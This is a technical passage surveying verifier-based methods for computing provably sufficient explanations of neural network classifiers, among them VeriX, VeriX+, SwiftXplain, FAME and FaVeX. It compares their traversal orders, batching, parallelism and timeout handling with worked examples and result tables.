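The traversal order determines which explanation the deletion algorithm returns. VeriX, a program by Wu, Wu and Barrett, chooses the order by measuring how sensitive the network is to each pixel. It sets each pixel in turn to 0 or inverts it, runs the network again and records how much the output for class c falls. VeriX then tests the pixels in order of increasing sensitivity, since it can probably free the least sensitive ones.

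In the three-feature example, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score from 2 to −2, while setting x₂ or x₃ to 0 raises it to 3. Feature 1 therefore comes last, and the algorithm returns the minimum explanation {1} instead of {2, 3}.

When VeriX tested pixels in order of sensitivity, its explanations for digits averaged 181 pixels with a radius of 5%, compared with 294 when it tested them in random order. For traffic signs with a radius of 0.5%, the averages were 357 and 384. The sensitivity order took slightly longer, 175 seconds against 157 for digits and 854 against 814 for signs. The number of queries is the same for any order, but freeing more pixels gives the verifier a larger region to search.

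Wu, Wu and Barrett also compared VeriX with Anchors, the sampling method that La Malfa and colleagues tested on text. Anchors took only 13 seconds per digit, but its explanations averaged 495 pixels. Wu, Wu and Barrett tested 100 of these explanations by combining each with parts of 1,000 other images from the same dataset. The class stayed the same every time for only 37 of the 100. The paper lists VeriX's explanations as 100% robust in the same comparison, but that figure refers to VeriX's proof for changes of up to 5%. Combining an explanation with another image can change pixels by much more, and an ε-AXp gives no guarantee for changes that large.

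The sensitivity measure does not depend on the radius ε either. Setting a pixel to 0 changes a white pixel a lot but leaves a black one unchanged, although the ball allows both to change by up to ε. VeriX therefore inverts pixels instead for digits, which have mostly black backgrounds, but inverting a mid-grey pixel does not change it, so the pixel appears to have no effect.

VeriX+, the 2024 program by Wu and colleagues, measures each pixel's effect within the ball instead. It lets one pixel vary by up to ε, fixes the rest, and calculates a lower bound on the network's output for class c. It uses bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. The resulting range contains every output the network can produce, although it may be wider than necessary. Pixels with the highest lower bounds come first in the traversal order. Because the bounds affect only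 this order, a loose bound can make the explanation larger but not incorrect.

For a linear score under ℓ∞, this order always leads to a minimum ε-AXp. The falls that the features allow add up, so freeing the features with the smallest falls first frees as many as possible before the total exceeds the margin. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, because two pixels that have little effect separately can have a large effect together, and a ranking based on one pixel at a time misses this.

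### Freeing pixels in batches

VeriX+ also reduces the number of queries by testing pixels in blocks. It splits the pixels, in traversal order, into two halves and tries to free the first half. If that is safe, it tries to free the second half too. Whenever a half is not safe to free, VeriX+ splits it again and finishes with the first part before moving on to the second.

Suppose there are 16 pixels and only pixel 14 has to stay fixed. The queries are:

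| Pixels free during the query | Adversarial example? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | no | free 1–8 |
| 1–16 | yes | divide 9–16 |
| 1–12 | no | free 9–12 |
| 1–16 | yes | divide 13–16 |
| 1–14 | yes | divide 13–14 |
| 1–13 | no | free 13 |
| 1–14 | yes | keep 14 fixed |
| 1–13 and 15 | no | free 15 |
| 1–13, 15 and 16 | no | free 16 |

The program makes nine queries instead of 16. Two of the nine are unnecessary, because the printed algorithm makes the queries for pixels 1–16 and pixels 1–14 twice each. A program that stored its earlier answers would need seven.

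This method returns the same explanation as testing the pixels one by one in the same order. If a block is safe to free as a whole, every part of it is safe too, so one-by-one testing would free all its pixels. If the block is not safe, the program divides it to find the pixels that have to stay fixed.

Batch search needs only two queries in the best case, when the classifier is ε-robust at v. In the worst case, when every pixel has to stay fixed, an image of 1,024 pixels takes 1,535 queries, about 50% more than one-by-one testing.

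The next table compares VeriX with the improved versions, using the same images, networks, verifier and radii as the earlier comparison of halving with one-by-one testing.

| Images and network | Pixels, VeriX order | Pixels, bounds order | Seconds, VeriX | Seconds, VeriX order in batches | Seconds, bounds order in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 186.7 | 179.5 | 92.3 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
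| Digits, convolutional | 105.7 | 100.8 | 439.2 | 46.3 | 42.0 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529.4 | 333.6 | 614.9 | 233.8 | 149.7 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569.0 | 355.8 | 1,897.6 | 394.0 | 251.0 |
| Photographs, fully connected | 588.9 | 465.8 | 438.0 | 292.2 | 238.8 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 664.8 | 553.5 | 1,617.0 | 448.2 | 371.1 |

The batch versions are faster partly because they check the likeliest rival classes first. Most of the remaining speedup comes from the batches. The new order contributes more when the explanation becomes much smaller, as it does for traffic signs. Without batches, the new order made explanations slower to compute for two of the convolutional networks, those for signs and photographs.

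For digits, the new order removed only 4% to 5% of the pixels. Wu and colleagues suspect that the older explanations were already close to the minimum size, but did not compute any minimum explanations to check. The radius may also matter. At a radius of 1%, setting a pixel to 0 or to its opposite does not reliably show what small changes can do, so the older order had more room for improvement on signs and photographs.

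The networks in these experiments are very small. According to the layouts in the paper's appendix, each has 20 ReLUs, while the ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs and only five input features. The results therefore show how the method performs with many input features, but give little evidence of how it would perform on a large network.

Results for the same program can also differ a lot between papers. VeriX's explanations for convolutional traffic-sign networks average 357 pixels in the original paper, with a radius of 0.5%, and 569 pixels in the VeriX+ paper, with a radius of 1%. The networks were also trained separately.

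### Running verifier calls in parallel

Izza and colleagues' program, SwiftXplain, avoids the problem of combining "safe" answers by putting the features in order and having each processor fix a different number of them, starting from the first. One processor fixes only the first feature, another fixes the first two, another the first three, and so on. Each processor frees the rest.

Fixing more features never introduces new adversarial examples. So if the processors are ordered by how many features they fix, their answers change from "unsafe" to "safe" at most once. Suppose the first "safe" answer comes from fixing the first r features. The program frees every feature after r. It keeps feature r, because fixing only the features before it still allows an adversarial example. It then repeats the search among the features before r, with r fixed.

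At ε = 0.45 with the order 3, 2, 1, fixing feature 3 alone is unsafe, because features 1 and 2 can lower the score by 2.25. Fixing features 3 and 2 is safe, so the program frees feature 1 and keeps feature 2. In the next round, fixing feature 2 alone is unsafe, so the program also keeps feature 3 and returns {2, 3}.

This is sound because, after each round, the verifier has proved in a single query that no adversarial example exists when exactly the features freed so far are free. The program never combines "safe" answers from separate queries.

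When there are fewer processors than features, the program first tests widely spaced points in the list and then searches the section where the answer changes. With 32 processors, it can find the right feature among 1,024 in two rounds. It also stops any call whose answer can be inferred from a finished call.

On a single processor, the same search takes about ten queries to find each feature to keep in a list of 1,024, and it restarts after each one. Izza and colleagues found that this search always needed more queries than the image had pixels. Wu and colleagues' batch search avoids these restarts, but it is sequential, and they leave parallel versions to future work.

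Towards the end, most of the features left on the list belong in the explanation, and finding them one per round is slow. SwiftXplain then switches to combining "unsafe" answers. Each processor frees a different feature and keeps the rest of the list fixed. If every processor finds an adversarial example, the program keeps all the tested features. If some features are safe to free, it frees one of them at random and repeats the test.

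The printed version of this step wastes some information. When a round finds both safe and unsafe features, the program frees one safe feature and ignores the unsafe ones. It could keep all the unsafe features immediately, because freeing another feature cannot make them safe.

Izza and colleagues tested the program on 25 images per network. They chose the ℓ∞ radii separately for each network and limited each explanation to four hours. They used the complete verifier MN-BaB because Marabou could not handle their larger networks, which had up to about 10,000 neurons for digits and 95,000 for traffic signs. Both methods used VeriX's sensitivity order.

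| Images and network | Pixels, one by one | Pixels, parallel | Parallel rounds | Seconds, one by one | Seconds, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 448 | 447 | 54 | 63.1 | 12.2 |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 309 | 313 | 74 | 65.1 | 16.2 |
| Traffic signs, large convolutional | none finished | 174 | 45 | over 4 hours | 4,449 |
| Digits, small fully connected | 177 | 180 | 111 | 220.4 | 85.1 |
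| Digits, fully connected | 231 | 229 | 183 | 150.6 | 136.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | none finished | 116 | 52 | over 4 hours | 5,133 |

SwiftXplain was between 1.1 and 5.2 times as fast on the four networks where both methods finished, but it had 60 processor cores, compared with two for the one-by-one method. On the larger of the two fully connected digit networks, SwiftXplain finished 14 seconds sooner but reserved about 27 times as much processor time. Each parallel round also took roughly three to four times as long as an ordinary query, partly because a round can't end until every answer it needs has arrived.

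The two large convolutional networks provide the stronger evidence for the method. One-by-one testing can explain a digit in four hours only if queries average 18 seconds or less. On the convolutional digit network, a parallel round took 99 seconds, but the program ran only 52 rounds.

These times cannot be compared with those for VeriX+, because the networks, radii, verifiers and numbers of processors all differ.

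### Speeding up contrastive explanations

In December 2024, Izza and Marques-Silva adapted the parallel method to ε-CXps in a program called SwiftCXp. Each processor now frees a different amount of the list and fixes the rest. The first processor with enough free features for an adversarial example identifies a feature that must stay free, and the program fixes all the features after it. When few features remain, the program fixes each feature in a group separately. If none of these tests leaves an adversarial example, the whole group must stay free.

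SwiftCXp also skips testing every pixel that the initial adversarial example leaves unchanged. The third column below shows the share of pixels that still needed testing. The baseline in the last column is the version of the search that makes one verifier call at a time, while SwiftCXp ran 30 at once.

| Images and network | ℓ∞ radius | Pixels left to test | Pixels in the ε-CXp | Seconds, SwiftCXp | Baseline runs over 4 hours |
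|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.15 | 99% | 216 | 68.4 | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 0.008 | 99% | 130 | 17.9 | 100% |
| Digits, fully connected | 0.08 | 59% | 186 | 588.1 | 20% |
| Digits, small fully connected | 0.08 | 49% | 66 | 91.3 | 35% |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.15 | 72% | 572 | 932.8 | 100% |

The initial adversarial example ruled out up to half the pixels for digits but almost none for traffic signs, probably because most pixels in a digit image are black. Black pixels already have a value of 0, so an attack has to leave them unchanged when darkening them would help. Traffic-sign images contain few completely black or white pixels, so an attack can change nearly every pixel in whichever direction helps.

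For the small fully connected digit network, the baseline averaged 75.1 seconds, less than SwiftCXp. But this average evidently excludes the 35% of runs that reached the time limit, whereas SwiftCXp finished on every image.

The baseline is also weak. On the other fully connected digit network, it made an average of 1,235 queries, although testing pixels one by one never takes more than 785. The number of queries also doesn't explain why the baseline failed on every traffic sign. An ε-CXp of 130 pixels would need about 1,300 queries, which fit into four hours if they average 11 seconds each, and a whole round of SwiftCXp on the traffic-sign network took only 0.28 seconds. Some queries may have run for a very long time, and the parallel version may have avoided them by stopping calls it no longer needed.

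The ε-CXps for the convolutional digit network contain 572 of the 784 pixels on average. Despite this size, each is minimal, so no adversarial example within the radius changes only some of its pixels.

For models that can be translated into logical constraints, Izza and Marques-Silva also describe how to find a smallest ε-CXp. A solver looks for an adversarial example within distance ε that leaves as many features as possible at their values in v. The printed formula mistakenly requires this example to have class c instead of a different class, so the best solution would be v itself, with no features changed.

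To see which pixels matter in many attacks, they also computed 100 ε-CXps for each image on two of the networks and scored each pixel by the share of these explanations that contain it. An image may have far more than 100 ε-CXps, so the scores can depend on which ones the program finds first.

### Explaining a smaller network first

Ordering, batching and parallel search don't change the network, so each query can still be slow. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* instead starts with a smaller, simplified version of the network, called an abstraction, and moves to more detailed versions as it builds the explanation.

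An abstraction is useful for this purpose if it gives a range for each output that always contains the original network's output. Suppose we fix a set X of features and show that, for every input in the ball, the abstraction's lowest possible output for class c is higher than its highest possible output for any other class. Then X is sufficient for the abstraction. It is also sufficient for the original network, which must choose class c because its outputs lie within the same ranges.

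The ranges may overlap even when the original network never changes its class, so the abstraction can indicate an adversarial example that does not exist. As with any false alarm from a verifier, the explanation remains sufficient but may not be minimal.

The three-feature example at ε = 0.45 shows both effects. Suppose the abstraction gives the score only to within 1.2. To be sure that the true score stays at or above 0, we can allow a fall of at most 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. We test the features in the order 1, 2, 3. We have to keep feature 1 because freeing it could lower the score by 1.8. We can free feature 2, but we then have to keep feature 3 because freeing both could lower the score by 0.9. The resulting set {1, 3} is sufficient for the original classifier but not minimal.

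Now suppose a more detailed abstraction gives the score to within 0.3, so we can allow a fall of 1.7. Starting from {1, 3}, we still have to keep feature 1, but we can now free feature 3. This leaves {1}, and a final check on the original classifier confirms that we cannot free feature 1. We did not have to test feature 2 again because the coarse abstraction had already freed it.

According to *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the method is substantially faster than existing verification-based methods and produces much smaller explanations. It is faster because a verifier has less to search in a smaller network. The smaller explanations are more surprising, because the deletion algorithm already returns a minimal explanation if the verifier answers every query. The older methods may keep unnecessary pixels because their queries on the full network run out of time.

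The set from each stage is a sufficient explanation for the original network, so a user can watch it shrink as the abstraction becomes more detailed and stop once the set is small enough.

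## What can be guaranteed when the verifier gives no answer?

The deletion algorithm returns an ε-AXp if the verifier answers every query, but on networks with thousands of ReLUs many queries end without an answer. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. They calculate a lower bound on how far the output for class c stays above the outputs for the other classes in the region. If the bound is not positive, they choose a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and treat the two cases separately. The number of cases can double with every ReLU, so users set a time limit.

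Incomplete verifiers calculate the bound without splitting into cases, which is quick but leaves a query undecided whenever the bound is too loose. Wu, Wu and Barrett ran VeriX with such a verifier on networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons. The explanations were still sufficient but larger than necessary.

### Keeping undecided features fixed

When the verifier times out on a feature, Huang and Marques-Silva's algorithm keeps that feature fixed. The resulting explanation can include features it doesn't need, as the three-feature classifier at (1, 1, 1) shows. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.45 and the order 3, 2, 1, the algorithm normally returns {1}. If the verifier times out on feature 3, the algorithm keeps feature 3, frees feature 2, and keeps feature 1 because features 1 and 2 together can lower the score by 2.25, more than the margin of 2. It returns {1, 3}, which is sufficient but not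 minimal, since {1} is also sufficient.

A timeout does not always make the explanation larger. If the verifier times out only on feature 1, the algorithm still returns {1}, but it has no adversarial example to show that feature 1 has to stay.

Huang and Marques-Silva say that the quality of the result depends on the number of timeouts. We can make this more precise. Suppose the algorithm keeps k features and the verifier timed out on t of them. For each of the other k − t features, the verifier found an adversarial example that agrees with v on the rest of the final set. Every sufficient subset of the final set must therefore include those k − t features, so at most t features are unnecessary. In {1, 3}, only feature 3 might be unnecessary.

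When a query times out in the search for an ε-CXp, the safe choice is to free the feature again, so that the final set still has a witness. With ε = 0.45 and the order 1, 2, 3, timeouts on features 2 and 3 would leave {1, 2, 3}, a weak ε-CXp that contains two smaller ones. If the first query times out, the program has neither a witness nor a proof of robustness, so it cannot report anything. The search for an ε-AXp never fails in this way, because the set of all features is always sufficient.

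### Spending limited time on a smaller network

A program can also give the verifier easier queries, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* does by simplifying the network. When a simplified network seems to allow an adversarial example, the program runs that input on the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature has to stay in the explanation. If not, the program tests the feature again on a more detailed network.

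With enough time, this method and the deletion algorithm converge to the same explanation, so its smaller explanations come from using limited time better. The experiments allowed 100 seconds for each handwritten digit, and any pixel that the program had not freed by then stayed in the explanation. Explanations averaged 409 pixels with the deletion algorithm and 204 with the new method. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, the averages were 449 and 308.

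The experiments also included simplified networks of a single fixed size, all of which did worse than moving between sizes. For digits, a network with 10% of the neurons left 507 pixels in the explanation, one with 50% left 286, and one with 90% left 373. The smallest network gave bounds too loose to free many pixels, while the largest was too slow to test them all.

### Leaving undecided features free

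De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, handle timeouts differently. Their program, FaVeX, includes an undecided feature in the explanation but leaves it free during later tests. It divides the features into three groups:

- Invariants are the features that the verifier has proved safe to free.
- Counterfactuals are the features for which the verifier found an adversarial example.
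- Unknowns are the features on which it reached no decision.

The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns. It is sufficient because the verifier has proved that the invariants are safe to free together. De Palma and colleagues call it a "verifier-optimal robust explanation". If the verifier answers every query, there are no unknowns and the result is an ordinary ε-AXp.

Leaving the unknowns free makes adversarial examples easier to find. For example, in the earlier image with 784 equally weighted pixels, under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.02, an adversarial example exists once 393 pixels are free. Suppose the verifier finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, but its bounds are so loose that it can prove safety for at most 196 free pixels.

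The usual method frees the first 196 pixels. Every later test then has 197 free pixels, too many for a proof and too few for an adversarial example, so all 588 remaining tests time out. FaVeX also frees the first 196, but it leaves the next 196 free as unknowns. From then on, each test has 393 free pixels and finds an adversarial example. Both methods return the same 588 pixels as the explanation, but with FaVeX 392 of them have an adversarial example and only 196 are timeouts.

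In this example, the 392 counterfactuals are an ε-AXp. This happens whenever the invariants and unknowns are safe to free together. The counterfactuals are then sufficient, and none can be left out because each has an adversarial example that changes no other counterfactual. FaVeX cannot confirm this, but a stronger verifier could with a single query.

De Palma and colleagues compared the two ways of treating timeouts on convolutional networks for digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs. CNN-3 has about 25,000 ReLUs and CNN-7 about 230,000, and both were trained to resist small changes to the input. They ran both versions in FaVeX, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. The table gives averages.

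| Network and images | ℓ∞ radius | Pixels, undecided fixed | Pixels, undecided free | Counterfactuals, undecided free | Seconds, undecided fixed | Seconds, undecided free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits | 0.25 | 248 | 255 | 160 | 2,690 | 613 |
| CNN-3, photographs | 8/255 | 461 | 462 | 210 | 8,984 | 1,151 |
| CNN-7, digits | 0.25 | 452 | 457 | 207 | 14,318 | 4,447 |
| CNN-7, photographs | 16/255 | 731 | 733 | 467 | 25,487 | 6,533 |

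When undecided features stayed fixed, the program found no adversarial examples on any of the four benchmarks. After seven hours of computation on a photograph, any of the 731 pixels might have been unnecessary. Leaving the undecided features free made the explanations at most 3% larger and cut the time by 69% to 87%.

The averages cover ten images for CNN-3 and only three for CNN-7, so they are rough. The difference between no adversarial examples and hundreds is too large to be due to chance in the sample, but the exact speed-ups may differ on other images.

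### What the three groups show

An adversarial example for a counterfactual feature may also change unknowns, so it proves only that every ε-AXp inside the explanation contains that feature or at least one unknown. It does not prove that the counterfactual has to stay in the explanation.

De Palma and colleagues nevertheless regard counterfactuals as more important to the decision than unknowns. The three-feature classifier shows how this ranking can be wrong. With ε = 0.45 and the order 1, 2, 3, suppose the verifier times out on feature 1 and FaVeX leaves that feature free. Feature 1 can then change the class together with feature 2 or with feature 3, so features 2 and 3 both become counterfactuals. The explanation is {1, 2, 3}, and its only unknown is feature 1, which has the largest weight. If FaVeX had kept feature 1 fixed after the timeout, it would have freed the other two and returned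 the minimum explanation, {1}.

This result also conflicts with the paper's definition of a verifier-optimal explanation, which requires that the verifier be unable to prove safety when any single feature of the explanation is freed along with the invariants. Here there are no invariants, and the verifier could easily prove that freeing feature 2 alone is safe.

The same problem appears in the paper's introductory example, a small network for breast cancer data with nine features. The verifier proves that features 1 to 5 are safe to free, finds an adversarial example for feature 6 and times out on feature 7. It proves that feature 8 is safe to free if feature 7 is fixed, but finds an adversarial example if feature 7 is also free, so feature 8 enters the explanation. The paper's theorem that FaVeX always meets the definition is therefore false, although the explanations are still sufficient.

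The printed algorithm could also be improved easily. If the order is 3, 2, 1 and the verifier times out on feature 3, the next query frees features 2 and 3 together, and the verifier may prove that this is safe. FaVeX then marks feature 2 as an invariant but leaves feature 3 as an unknown, even though the proof covers both. It could mark every unknown as an invariant after each such proof. These proofs would probably be rare, because a proof for a larger region is usually harder to find.

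### Reusing work between queries

Consecutive queries usually differ by one feature, so FaVeX saves time by reusing work from the last query. It starts branch and bound from the cases into which it divided that query. It also starts its search for an adversarial example from the point that came closest to changing the class in the last search, and varies only the newly freed feature.

Suppose we have freed feature 1 of the three-feature classifier at ε = 0.45, and the last search ended at (0.55, 1, 1), where the score is 0.2. When we then free feature 2, the restricted search only has to raise x₂ from that point. At (0.55, 1.45, 1) the score is −0.25, so the class changes.

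FaVeX first tests features in batches, like VeriX+, but gives each batch only a tenth of the normal time limit. Once it reaches a single feature that it cannot free, it tests all the remaining features one by one. By that point, long runs of features that are safe to free are unlikely, and splitting batches mostly adds queries.

The next table shows the average time in seconds as De Palma and colleagues added these techniques one after another. The first two columns give averages over 100 images for fully connected networks with 100 ReLUs. The CNN-7 columns give averages over three images each, with undecided features left free.

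| Version | Traffic signs, 100 ReLUs | Photographs, 100 ReLUs | Digits, CNN-7 | Photographs, CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 688 | 468 | 7,980 | 6,869 |
| Batches | 477 | 198 | 9,165 | 8,284 |
| Batches, stored cases | 275 | 111 | 9,116 | 8,231 |
| Batches, stored cases, restricted search | 55 | 25 | 5,407 | 8,305 |
| FaVeX | 30 | 14 | 4,447 | 6,533 |

On the small networks, every technique helped, and FaVeX was 14 to 16 times as fast as batches alone. On CNN-7, storing cases made almost no difference. De Palma and colleagues suggest that, with so many ReLUs, a good split for one query is unlikely to help with the next. Batches were slower than one-by-one testing because most of the explanations were large.

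For photographs on CNN-7, FaVeX was only 5% faster than one-by-one testing, so leaving undecided features free accounted for almost all of the drop from 25,487 to 6,533 seconds in the earlier table. For digits, the restricted search also raised the number of counterfactuals from 151 to 196, so whether a pixel counts as a counterfactual or an unknown depends partly on how hard the program searches.

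### Adding up the worst effects

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids most separate queries by using more of the information that a verifier computes. It calculates how much each feature could contribute to a change of class. These amounts can be added up to identify features that are safe to free together, which a yes-or-no answer for each feature does not show.

For each rival class i, a bound-propagation method called CROWN finds a linear function of the input that is never smaller than the output for i minus the output for c. Let bᵢ be the value of this function at v, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that feature j can add to it by moving within distance ε. Freeing a set A is safe if

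bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every rival class i,

where the sum runs over the features in A. Boumazouza and colleagues call this condition an "abstract batch certificate". It ensures that no rival's output can exceed the output for c while only the features in A vary.

Finding the largest set that meets the condition is a knapsack problem. Each rival class has a capacity of −bᵢ, each feature has a weight of cᵢⱼ for that class, and the aim is to include as many features as possible without exceeding any capacity. With two classes there is only one capacity, so taking the features in order of increasing weight is enough. With more classes the problem is NP-hard, so FAME uses a greedy method that expresses each weight as a share of the class's capacity and takes the feature whose largest share across the classes is smallest.

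The paper gives an example with budgets of 10 for class 1 and 20 for class 2:

| Feature | Cost for class 1 | Cost for class 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The greedy method frees feature 3 and then feature 1, which uses 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing feature 2 as well would bring the total for class 1 to 12, so the method keeps it fixed.

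For the three-feature classifier at ε = 0.45, the linear bound is exact. The budget is 2 and the features' costs are 1.8, 0.45 and 0.45. FAME frees features 2 and 3 and returns the minimum explanation {1} after calculating the bounds once.

In a deep network, bounds that allow every feature to vary can be so loose that bᵢ is positive for some rival, which makes the budget negative and prevents FAME from freeing anything. FAME therefore calculates bounds for inputs in which at most m features change. These bounds are tighter and still valid for freeing any set of up to m features. The program tries each possible m and frees the largest set it finds. It then calculates new bounds that allow those features and up to m others to vary, and repeats until it can free nothing more. The test as printed lets the set reach m + 1 features, one more than the bounds cover, so a correct program needs a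 stricter limit.

Finally, FAME uses CROWN to test the remaining features individually. Boumazouza and colleagues say their method removes the need for a traversal order, but this last step still takes an order as input.

### How FAME compares with VeriX+

A FAME explanation is sufficient for the network but minimal only according to CROWN's bounds. To obtain an ordinary ε-AXp, Boumazouza and colleagues first use attacks to identify features that must stay in the explanation, then run VeriX+ with the complete verifier Marabou on the rest. They tested FAME alone and this combination on four small networks from the VeriX+ experiments, with ℓ∞ radii of 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. The table gives averages over the images for which the networks were not robust.

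| Images and network | Features, VeriX+ | Features, FAME | Features, both | Seconds, VeriX+ | Seconds, FAME | Seconds, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 225 | 224 | 13.9 | 8.8 | 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 122 | 114 | 56.7 | 5.6 | 33.8 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 333 | 333 | 56.2 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 322 | 322 | 185.0 | 7.4 | 138.1 |

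FAME alone was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, and 25 times faster on the last. It also produced smaller explanations on three of them, although it does not guarantee minimality. This is possible because VeriX+ returns a minimal explanation, meaning that no feature can be removed from it, but not necessarily the smallest possible one.

On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations were 6% larger than those of VeriX+. On the fully connected digit network, the combined method took as long as VeriX+ alone. These results are exceptions to the paper's claim of consistent gains in size and time.

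The gains for digits also depend on an unexpectedly weak baseline. Boumazouza and colleagues report averages of 280 and 160 pixels for VeriX+. Wu and colleagues reported 180 and 101 for VeriX+ on their digit networks at the same radius, and both figures are lower than FAME's. The sets of images may differ, but Boumazouza and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

Another result for the fully connected traffic-sign network is hard to explain. A single greedy round left an average of 243 features, but repeated rounds left 333. The algorithm requires keeping the best result of the first round, so repeated rounds should never leave more features than a single round. The two averages may come from different images, or one of them may be wrong.

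VeriX+ removed few additional features when run after FAME. The average explanation shrank by 0.7 and 8.6 pixels on the digit networks and by at most 0.1 on the traffic-sign networks. The paper gives the "distance to minimality" for digits as 44 and 104 features, but these numbers appear to count the features that attacks had not shown to be necessary. Such a count is an upper bound on the number of unnecessary features, as the number of timeouts is for the deletion algorithm.

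Boumazouza and colleagues also tested ResNet-2B, a larger network with five convolutional layers that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory on it. With a radius of 2/255, a single round of FAME freed only about 6 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds with a limit on the number of changing pixels used tighter bounds to free 476 pixels on average, and took 32 minutes per image.

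However, the paper reports that the full procedure frees only 241 pixels on average. The additional steps cannot fix pixels that are already free, so the average should be at least 476 for the same images. The explanations contain about 548 or 783 pixels, depending on which average is right. In either case, we do not know how many of these pixels a complete verifier could free.

### Minimal according to which verifier?

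All these methods guarantee that an explanation is sufficient, but whether it counts as minimal depends on what the verifier can prove. A better verifier or a longer time limit can produce a smaller explanation for the same network.

This makes it risky to compare networks by the size of their explanations. With undecided pixels fixed, explanations for digits averaged 248 pixels for CNN-3 and 452 for CNN-7 at the same radius. CNN-7 may need more of the image fixed to guarantee its decisions, or it may only be harder to verify. The program found no adversarial examples for either network, so these averages do not show which is true.

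Testing one feature at a time also no longer establishes minimality, even if a set counts as sufficient only when the verifier proves it. The usual test works because every set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient. But a verifier with a time limit may time out when one feature is free and then find a proof when two are free, for example because it splits on a more useful ReLU.

Boumazouza and colleagues describe a case in which the bounds allow two features to be freed together but neither to be freed alone. This cannot happen with a single set of linear bounds, because a feature can always keep its value in v, so its worst contribution is never negative. But FAME calculates new bounds for each region, and the bounds for a larger region are not guaranteed to be looser in every respect. So even when the program cannot free any single feature from an explanation, it may still be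 able to free two together.

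## What does the study of robustness gain from explanations?

When a classifier is not ε-robust, a verifier can return an adversarial example, but this shows only one attack that works. The ε-CXps are all the minimal sets of features that an attacker could change to alter the prediction within distance ε, and each ε-AXp is a minimal set of features to protect to prevent every such attack.

### Attack routes and protection sets

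Suppose the three features of the running example are sensor readings, and class 1 means a machine may keep running. All three sensors read 1, and an attacker can shift the unprotected readings within an ℓ∞ distance of ε = 1.5. A protected sensor always reports its true value. The class changes if the score 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃ falls by more than its margin of 2.

A verifier might return the adversarial example (0.4, 1, 1), which has a score of −0.4. If an engineer then protects sensor 1, the attack (1, 2.1, 2.1) still works, because its score is −0.2. The table covers every choice of sensors.

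| Protected sensors | Largest fall in the score | Can an attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | yes |
| 1 | 3 | yes |
| 2 or 3 | 7.5 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | yes |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 1.5 | no |
| all | 0 | no |

The attack routes are the ε-CXps {1} and {2, 3}. The engineer has to protect sensor 1 and either sensor 2 or sensor 3, so the ε-AXps are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

If protection costs 5 for sensor 1, 3 for sensor 2 and 1 for sensor 3, the cheaper choice is {1, 3}, which costs 6. When every sensor costs something to protect, the cheapest adequate set is always an ε-AXp, because leaving out an unnecessary sensor saves money, but it may not be the smallest ε-AXp. At a radius of 0.45, the ε-AXps are {1} and {2, 3}, and protecting sensors 2 and 3 costs 4, which is less than the 5 for sensor 1 alone.

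These sets only describe sensors that are fully protected. If sensor 1 is protected, the engineer could also stop every attack by limiting the shifts in sensors 2 and 3 to 1 each, because the score could then fall by no more than 2. An ε-AXp can't describe this solution because it either fixes a feature or lets it move by the full ε.

The plan also applies to only one set of readings. If sensors 2 and 3 read 0, the score is 4 and protecting sensor 1 is enough. If they both read 2, the score is 0, any one sensor can change the class by itself, and the engineer has to protect all three. To work in several operating states, a fixed set of protected sensors must include at least one sensor from every ε-CXp of every state.

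Some standard tests for verifiers already restrict an attack to a few inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe one that uses networks for predicting how long an aircraft component will last. It lets between 2 and 16 inputs vary, by 5% to 40%. Another, for a large image classifier, lets anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values vary, and picks its pixels at random. Each test checks whether a given set of free inputs allows a violation, whereas finding an ε-CXp requires searching for a minimal set that allows one.

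### Explanations of more robust networks

As a network becomes more robust, its minimum ε-AXps should become smaller, and under one condition they provably cannot become larger. Suppose two classifiers put v in the same class, and every adversarial example for the first within distance ε is also one for the second. Then any set of fixed features that rules out every such adversarial example for the second classifier also does so for the first, so the first classifier's minimum ε-AXp cannot be larger than the second's.

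A classifier with fewer adversarial examples can still require us to hold more features fixed to block them. If a classifier has a hundred adversarial examples and all of them change feature 1, holding that feature fixed blocks them all. If another has only two, one that changes just feature 1 and one that changes just feature 2, we have to hold both features fixed.

The result also concerns minimum explanations, which programs rarely compute. Suppose we add 1.5 to the score in the running example, which removes some adversarial examples and creates none. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.75 and the order 1, 2, 3, the deletion algorithm returns {1} for the original classifier. For the new classifier, the margin is 3.5, so the algorithm can free feature 1, which lowers the score by at most 3, but it cannot also free a second feature. It therefore returns {2, 3}, a larger explanation, although the new classifier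 is more robust.

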